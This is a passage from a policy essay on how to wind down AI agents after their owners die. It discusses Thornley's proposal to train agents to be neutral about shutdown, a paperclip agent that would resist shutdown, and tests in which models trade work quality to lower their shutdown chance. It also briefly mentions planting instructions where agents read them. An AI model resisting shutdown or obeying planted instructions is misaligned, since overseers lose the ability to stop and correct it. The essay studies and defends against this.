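Fagerlin and Schneider reach a similar conclusion about medicine. They recommend giving a trusted person authority to decide instead of writing detailed instructions, because that person will know more when the decision is made than the patient could have known in advance. They would still suggest a living will to patients whose condition is plain, whose crisis is close and whose wishes are specific. An agent's owner can use both approaches, leaving fixed instructions for refunds and naming an executor to decide everything else.

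### Who will carry the plan out?

Banks have a public authority with trained staff and the legal power to take over, but no such authority exists for agents. If the owner named an executor who is willing to act, the agent is in a better position than most. Otherwise, the only candidates to shut it down may be its host, the company that supplies its computing, and the agent itself.

The host can stop the agent but earns money every month the agent runs, so it has little reason to check whether a customer who pays on time is still alive. It could also lose business if it cut off living customers by mistake. Because the host would not know whom to refund, it would probably act late and do no more than stop the agent.

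The agent is already running and has the details of its commitments, so it could wind down its own operations with less effort than anyone else. But this works only if it doesn't resist being stopped at the end. Some experiments suggest that AI models may resist shutdown in certain situations, although Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers the evidence so far very limited.

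### Thornley's proposal

Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents not to care how long they run. The obvious way to do this, making a short run and a long run exactly equally attractive, is very fragile. If the long run then became even slightly more useful, the agent would prefer it and might resist shutdown, while if the short run became slightly better, the agent might try to shut itself down.

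Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a lack of preference that survives such changes, and gives an example with ice cream. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and still do so after chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though you always prefer mint with chips to mint without them.

Thornley wants agents to treat running times in the same way. An agent would have preferences between "lives" of the same length, but not between lives of different lengths. This is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one of two options if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

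Thornley rejects the idea that such an agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown, arguing that a competent agent working in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it could stop soon or later, and its actions can only make some running times more likely than others.

An agent with no preference between running times should not give up anything to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if an ice cream shop spun a wheel to pick your flavour and you had no preference between the flavours, you would not pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley calls this property "neutrality" and proves that it follows from POST together with conditions that competent agents can be expected to satisfy.

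Thornley gives the example of a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and it can either let them or use some of its resources to resist.

| | Chance of stopping after step 1 | Paperclips made by then | Chance of stopping after step 2 | Paperclips made by then | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

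An agent that maximised the average would resist, since resisting averages 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown averages 1.2. A neutral agent compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips whether the run stops after step 1 (1 against 0) or step 2 (3 against 2). Resisting would only raise the chance of a longer run, which this agent does not value. So it allows shutdown, even though its goal is still wrong.

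### What the proof assumes

The proof covers situations in which resisting shutdown would leave the agent with fewer resources for its goal. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resistance takes time, energy or computing. But an agent might block a shutdown by accident. The paperclip agent could build its factory on top of the only off switch because the site was convenient. Thornley therefore recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

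A stranger exception arises when an agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. If it resisted and was still running, it might expect to make many more paperclips. Resisting would then look better for long runs and worse for short ones, so neutrality would no longer determine whether the agent resists. Thornley expects such cases to be rare and the resistance to be weak, because surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power. This argument depends on what agents are likely to believe, so it is less secure than the proof.

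Neutral agents could also create new agents that are not neutral. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to make a new one is to copy itself, that the copy would be neutral too, and that changing the copy would take difficult training. This reply is reasonable for an agent that builds its own helpers, but less reassuring for the camera agent, which might hire a parts buyer that runs on another company's model.

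The largest assumption is that developers can train POST into an agent. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, updated in October 2026, tests a method on four fairly small language models. In training, a model repeatedly chooses how long it will run and how good its work will be. It gets less reward for running times it has chosen often before. Since it cannot see its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose its running time at random.

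The researchers then tested the models on a kind of question they had not seen in training. In one, a model writing a legal summary has a 65% chance of an early shutdown. It can cut this to 25% by spending time on a script that manages its own running. This would raise the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, because summaries score higher when the shutdown comes later. A neutral model should still refuse, because the time spent on the script makes the summary worse whenever the shutdown comes.

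Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence the shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When there was little to gain by influencing it, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. The quality of the models' work, for the running time they chose, barely fell. These results are promising, but the models still sometimes gave something up to influence the shutdown, and a model may behave differently when it can prevent a real shutdown than when it answers a question about an imaginary one.

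### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In a simple computer game, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. A neutral agent presses the button only about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. Thornley could answer that agents in real use face uncertain running times and won't choose at random. But they would still refuse to spend resources on extra time, even if their owners would gladly have done so.

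He also thinks the theory ignores the difference that a request makes. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop if someone asks. A request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. If agents respond to requests this way, developers may not need to make them neutral.

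Thorstad mainly discusses shutdowns that would prevent a catastrophe, where an urgent request from the people in charge would be hard to misread. The argument is harder to apply in one respect when the owner is gone, because the owner would normally make the request. The bookkeeper or the check-in service could make it instead, but the agent would have to recognise their authority. The agent should also be suspicious, since a thief or a competitor might send the same message.

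### A neutral agent still needs a plan

Neutrality would make an agent easier for an executor to stop, but the agent would not stop itself. Thornley's argument applies to hastening shutdown as well as delaying it, so a neutral agent will not sacrifice anything to shut down sooner. If its owner dies, it keeps working until somebody or something intervenes.

A neutral agent may also be slow to prepare for shutdown. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each running time is. In one example, it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Counting both running times equally, the first option scores 1 + 1 and the second 0 + 3, so the agent waits for the $3. That is sensible if the chance of an early shutdown is 1%. But the agent would also wait if the chance were 99%, because the scores would be the same,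 even though waiting would then earn an average of 3 cents instead of $1. Developers can change how much each running time counts, but they do so in training, not as a shutdown approaches.

This suggests that a neutral camera agent would not hurry to refund its customers just because its computing was about to run out. It would need an instruction to refund them now, which it could follow because refunding them would be the better choice however long it kept running. It also would not pay for another month of computing just to finish the job, so somebody else has to fund the closing period in advance. The same reluctance could be useful in an agent with its own wallet, because it would let its hosting lapse unless it had some other reason to pay the bill.

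The trader cannot train her agent to be neutral, because she rents a model that another company built. Until she has good evidence that the company trained it to be neutral, her plan should give the bookkeeper a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as cancelling its access to the payment account.

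## Who would file, who would check, and what else could do the job

Requiring a wind-down plan makes sense for an agent that texts a clinic's patients, but would waste the time of a student whose agent only summarises papers. Large banks file their plans with an authority that reads them. An authority doing the same for agents would need a rule for who has to file, a way to find those people, and enough staff to read their plans. Other arrangements might protect customers more cheaply, because they don't need an official to read every plan.

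### Which agents would count

Congress used total assets to decide which banks must file. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the money it controls, but a rule could also use how long the agent can run unattended, how many people depend on it, or how much it does without asking anyone. Each measure would cover different agents, as four of the earlier examples show. The weekly actions in those examples are invented.

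| Agent | Money it controls | Outsiders who depend on it | Actions in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's paper summaries | None | None | 5,000 |
| Share trading | $10,000 | The broker | 50 |
| Camera shop | $2,400 | 12 buyers | 2,000 |
| Clinic reminders | None | 200 patients | 400 |

All four agents can run for weeks unattended, so running time alone does not separate them. A threshold of $5,000 would cover only the share-trading agent, whose losses fall mostly on its owner's heirs. A threshold of 1,000 actions a week would cover the student's agent but miss the clinic's. Only a count of the people affected would identify the clinic's agent, but that figure is the hardest to collect because owners may overlook people like the camera trader's friend with the repair shop.

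In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami argues that regulators should measure an agent's autonomy. Regulators often judge an AI model by how much computing went into training it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami objects that much of an agent's ability comes from the reasoning it does after training. That reasoning is also hard to measure, because agents can store results, reuse them and share work with one another.

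He would regulate how many actions an agent takes in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to 999 actions carry very low risk, regulators might allow 1,000. He argues that a long sequence of individually harmless actions can be harmful. His concern is human extinction, but the point also applies to a dead trader's shop, where failing to send one camera is a nuisance but failing to send forty means $8,000 in refunds.

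As a filing threshold, this measure would require plans for many busy but harmless agents. It works better as a limit, like the cap on actions that South suggests for credentials, because a limit stops an agent whether or not anyone has filed a plan.

A filing rule would probably have to combine measures. It might apply to deployers whose agents can run for more than 30 days without a person's approval and either hold over $10,000 of other people's money or provide a service that more than 100 people depend on. Of the four examples, only the clinic's supplier would have to file. The rule should count all of a deployer's agents together, or a company with 1,000 patients could assign 50 to each of 20 agents and stay below the threshold. It would also need a filing deadline for deployers that newly cross the threshold, since an online shop can go from ten customers to a thousand in a week.

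### A million plans

If a looser rule produced a million plans a year and an examiner spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 250,000 hours a year. A full-time examiner works roughly 1,800 hours a year, so the authority would need about 140 of them. The Federal Reserve had a similar number of staff, 144, reviewing living wills in 2015, but they had only a tiny fraction as many plans to review.

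At $150,000 a year per examiner, the reviews would cost $21 million, or $21 a plan. If each plan cost $500 to write and keep up, as in the earlier example, deployers would spend $500 million a year in total. Many small deployers would be wasting their money, because their agents could not do as much as $500 of harm.

Fifteen minutes is also too short to review a plan properly. An examiner could check that the plan names an executor and a reserve, but not whether the executor has agreed or the reserve is large enough. The authority would need about 1,100 examiners to spend two hours on each of a million plans. There may also be far more than a million. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a prediction by Amazon's chief executive that there will be billions of agents. A billion plans would take about 140,000 examiners, even at 15 minutes each.

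AI systems could read the plans instead, at much lower cost. They could find missing sections and compare the reserve with the number of open orders. But the most important facts, such as whether the bookkeeper still has the same phone number, are outside the document.

A narrow rule makes proper review practical. If only 5,000 deployers had to file, 45 examiners could review all the plans, with one examiner spending two full days on each. Filing is therefore plausible for companies whose agents serve thousands of people, but it is a poor way to reach everyone else who deploys agents.

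### Tying an agent to a person

An authority that receives a plan has to know which agent it covers and who is responsible for that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding, which it compares to the way licence plates connect cars to drivers. Somebody first checks who the person or company is, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public.

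The agent also needs its own identifier. Thousands of people may use the same AI model, so the identifier has to refer to one running instance, with its own user, memory and tools. Existing logins only partly identify an instance. The access token that lets the camera agent into the shop's email does not show that the same agent also uses the payment account, or that it started the subagent buying parts.

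These identifiers are useful only if other people's systems recognise them, and most don't yet. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design developed at a workshop in August 2026. An agent would register with an independent registry, which would record its owner. The agent would give businesses a pseudonym, and a business that had been cheated could ask the registry to trace the owner. A business might ignore the pseudonym for a small purchase and ask for much more than that before a large transfer. The design needs no new law or government agency, because companies could start with existing technical standards.

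If the owner has died, however, the registry would identify someone who can no longer act. It would also need the executor's name and contact details. The design includes a profile for each agent with room for extra information, so adding an executor should be easy.

Copying is harder to deal with. Hadfield and colleagues point out that agents can split, merge and make identical copies of themselves, and that a registry must handle agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. Nobody could file a separate plan for every copy. A sensible default would be to cover each copy and subagent under the plan of the agent that created it, so that the executor stops them all.

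### Four alternatives to filing

| Arrangement | How it works | Whom it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed plan | An authority reads each plan in advance | Deployers who never register | Deployers, plus the public or a fee for the examiners |
| Plan kept ready | Inspectors ask to see a sample of plans | Deployers too poor to fear a fine | Deployers, plus the cost of a few inspectors |
| Expiring permissions | The host stops the agent unless a person renews | Agents on their owners' own computers | Hosts, and living owners who forget to renew |
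| Bond or insurance | An outsider holds or promises the money for closing | Deployers who never buy cover | Deployers, with customers or taxpayers bearing any shortfall |
| Company that owns the agent | Contracts and money survive the founder | Agents that no company owns | Owners, through registration and capital |

Under the British approach, payment firms keep a resolution pack ready. An authority that inspected 1% of a million plans a year, for two hours each, would need only 11 inspectors. The fine would have to be large enough to offset the small chance of an inspection. If a plan costs $500 a year and a deployer has a 1% chance of inspection, the fine must exceed $50,000 for skipping the plan to cost more, on average, than keeping one.

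Many small deployers don't have $50,000, so the threat of a fine would be weakest for those who already have the least reason to plan. An inspector also can't fine an owner who has vanished. Inspectors wouldn't have to read every plan, but agents would still have to be registered so that inspectors had a list to sample from.

### Permissions that expire

The company that hosts an agent can impose the kind of 30-day limit described earlier, so that the agent stops unless a person renews it. A single host could do this now for its own customers, whereas identifiers won't help much until they are widely adopted.

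The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a million owners are like the camera trader, who is out of touch for more than 30 days once in 20 years and has a 2% yearly chance of dying or disappearing. Each year about 50,000 agents would stop because a living owner had been away and 20,000 because the owner was gone, so five out of seven stops would be mistakes. Phone and email reminders would prevent some of them, but hosts would still anger many customers, and few would adopt the rule unless their competitors had to as well.

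Expiry alone also only halts the agent. A better version would give different permissions different end dates. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry in which each permission can have a spending limit, a specified market and an expiry date. A business dealing with the agent would check the registry, and a transaction outside those limits would fail, as a card payment does when it is over the credit limit.

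With such permissions, the camera agent's right to take orders could end after 30 days of silence from its owner, while its right to answer customers and issue refunds lasted for 120. The owner who returned from six weeks in hospital would have lost some sales but could restart the agent's order-taking with one renewal. If the owner had died, the agent would already have stopped taking new orders and would still have the access it needed to settle the existing ones.

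Regulators would find hosts easier to supervise than deployers. If 50 companies hosted most of the agents, they could check 50 renewal systems instead of a million plans. A host could also offer customers a standard plan with a space for an executor's name, which a small deployer could fill out in minutes instead of spending $500.

### Bonds and abandoned wells

A bond is money, or a financial company's promise of money, that an authority can claim if somebody fails to do what they agreed. It differs from the trader's reserve because the law, not the owner, sets the amount. American governments have long relied on bonds for oil and gas wells. These wells resemble agents in one respect: the operator earns money while the well produces, but closing it only costs money, and that cost comes at the end, when the operator may be bankrupt or gone.

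An oil or gas operator on federal land must post a bond with the Bureau of Land Management before disturbing the surface. If the operator doesn't plug the well and restore the land, the bureau can use the bond to pay for the work. A well is "orphaned" when the operator has left, no one else is liable and the bond is too small to cover the work, so the government has to pay.

GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008. The bureau puts the average cost of cleaning up a well at $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, so the average bond would have covered about 3% of the cost. Costs vary widely, but the group's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* notes that the bonds for 99.5% of wells would not have covered even GAO's low estimate of $20,000 per well.

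The main reason was that the law allowed operators to post a fixed minimum, and most did. The minimums were $10,000 for all of an operator's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all those in a state and $150,000 for all those in the country. Regulators had set these amounts in the 1950s and 1960s and never adjusted them for inflation. The amounts also didn't vary with the number or depth of the wells. The bureau reported in 2024 that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, so a $150,000 bond would provide about $508 per well.

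Texas takes well depth into account when setting bonds, but its rate is too low. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* reports that companies bonding wells one by one pay $2 per foot, while the state estimated in 2024 that plugging cost about $16 per foot. For a well 5,000 feet deep, the bond would be $10,000, but plugging would cost about $80,000. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, spent $62 million on plugging wells in the 2025 fiscal year, and the number of abandoned wells still rose by 1,682, according to its *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report*.

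Most operators on federal land have not walked away from their wells. The bureau manages about 91,000 wells capable of production, and it identified 89 new orphaned wells between July 2017 and April 2019. Bonds are meant to cover the few operators who do leave, but those operators' bonds were far too small.

In April 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised its minimum bonds for oil and gas operators to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state, and abolished nationwide bonds (*BLM Final Onshore Oil and Gas Leasing Rule Bonding Fact sheet*, 2024). Its June 2026 proposal, *Oil and Gas Leasing*, would restore the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. The bureau argues that high bonds tie up capital and that many small operators may be unable to get them. It concedes that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to clean up, but says it can demand more from risky operators when it reviews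 their bonds, at least once every five years.

Bonds for agents would face the same pressure. Small deployers would complain that they couldn't afford an adequate bond, and some would be right. A fixed amount would also go out of date much faster than it did for wells, because an agent's obligations can multiply in two weeks, so a review every five years would be too infrequent. The amount would have to rise automatically with the number of unfinished orders, or the agent would have to stop taking orders when it reached the limit of its bond. The size of a bond that covers a fleet should depend on the number of agents in it.

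Having the payment company hold buyers' money is a simpler way to cover refunds, because the amount held grows with every sale. A bond is more useful for costs that aren't tied to a particular customer, such as paying someone to hand over the clinic's message schedule.

### Insurance

Pearson suggests requiring insurance for agents, perhaps as a condition of buying computing power. The law already requires drivers to have insurance because few could pay for a five-car pile-up out of their savings. Pearson's proposal is for agents that have no owner, but insurance is easier to arrange while the owner is alive.

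Insurance could also be cheaper than a reserve. Closing the camera shop cost $2,610, and the trader had a 2% chance each year of needing it, so an insurer would expect to pay about $52 a year. Even if it charged double to cover its own costs and profit, the premium would be $104, compared with $231 a year for the full reserve. The saving comes from pooling, because most owners do not die in any given year and their premiums pay for those who do.

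An insurer has a reason to check the plan carefully, because it pays if the plan fails. It might call the executor once a year, or charge less if the plan has been rehearsed, much as the FDIC proposes to reward banks that are prepared for their own failure. Insurers would then replace some of the examiners.

Insurers would have little data at first, because nobody has collected figures on how often agents lose their owners or what it costs. Pearson also warns that insurance works only if premiums reflect risk, and that an agent may be able to escape its record by taking a new identity. A careless deployer could escape its own record by closing one company and opening another. The cover must also outlast the person who pays for it. A policy with monthly premiums might lapse in the weeks after the owner's death, just when the executor needs to claim.

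### A company that owns the agent

A company continues to exist after its founder dies. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

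A secret digital key controls the A-corp. An AI manager holds the key and uses it to sign the company's actions. It can also issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. The registry holds a matching public key, so a bank can check within a fraction of a second that an instruction comes from the company. The law would treat every action signed this way as the company's own, so nobody would have to work out which short-lived copy of the AI took it.

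If the trader's shop had been an A-corp, it would still have owed the buyers their cameras after her death. It would also have owned the payment account, so her bank would have had less reason to freeze it, and the bookkeeper could have paid the refunds from it. Her shares would have passed to her brother.

But the brother still wouldn't have known about the agent, and the AI manager would have gone on selling cameras with full legal authority. An A-corp is good at keeping a business running, but the shop needed to be wound down. Pearson also notes that the proposal assumes an identifiable human owner, so it does little for an agent that has already lost one.

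It could also weaken the incentive to plan. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. They reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable in some cases, for example if they left a company with too little money for its business. That helps only if the owner is alive or has left an estate. Hadfield and colleagues share the concern that people might use legal personhood for agents to escape liability, and doubt that accountability requires personhood.

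Annual renewal would fix part of this. The registry could ask each A-corp's owner to confirm once a year that they still own it, and suspend the key's power to make new contracts if nobody answered. The company would then survive long enough to pay its debts, but not indefinitely without an owner.

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer dealing with registered A-corps, because they could sue one that broke a contract. But Arbel and colleagues do not think this preference is enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know who the other party is. They would eventually require agents that take significant actions to register, and require businesses to check the registration. A lighter version would cover only agents in risky fields such as finance and health care, including the one that sends the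 clinic's reminders.

Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a proposal from President Javier Milei for such companies, and that Delaware introduced one for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. If either becomes law, the form that founders already have to fill in would be a natural place to require an executor's name.

### What a register would miss and what it would give away

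Anyone can run an open-source agent on a home computer without filing a form or renewing with a host. Official records could therefore miss these agents, just as they miss most of America's unplugged orphaned oil wells after 150 years of poor record-keeping. The US Geological Survey's *Analysis of the United States Documented Unplugged Orphaned Oil and Gas Well Dataset* cites an estimate of 310,000 to 800,000 such wells with no recorded location, more than the number on record.

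An agent run from someone's home still needs services from companies that regulators can reach, such as a bank or a payment processor, if it deals with other people. Pearson describes a suggestion by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan to borrow from the law of the sea, which treats a ship as suspect simply because it flies no country's flag. Businesses could likewise refuse any unregistered agent. Someone determined to evade the rule could still use stolen credentials or find a supplier who doesn't ask about registration. The rule would mostly catch owners who were already willing to comply, but they are also the most likely to write a decent plan once reminded.

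A register might fill up with formulaic plans, as the FCA's experience with payment firms suggests, and an AI system can now write a convincing one in seconds. Chan and colleagues cite as a warning TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies in the early days of the internet, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others. A seal for agents with wind-down plans could mislead customers in the same way.

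Testing the plans would be more reliable than reading them. Once a year, the host could send the executor a message that needs an answer within a week, and switch off the agent's right to take orders for an hour to see whether it stops. Software could run a million of these tests. They would not show whether the reserve is large enough, but they would find executors who have died and phone numbers that no longer work, which an examiner with 15 minutes to read a plan would miss.

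A register could also help thieves. If the plans listed passwords and access keys, one break-in would expose every agent on the register, so the keys should stay wherever the owner keeps them. Even without keys, the register would show which agents control a lot of money. Chan and colleagues add that if attackers know which services an agent often uses, they can plant instructions for it there. Records of missed check-ins would be even more dangerous, because they would show which agents nobody was watching.

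Hadfield and colleagues would keep sensitive details with a neutral third party, which would disclose them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. That protects the owner's identity and finances well, but it is too slow for a shop with forty unsent orders and nobody in charge. When an owner stops answering, the register should automatically tell the executor, and only the executor, which agent is affected and who hosts it.
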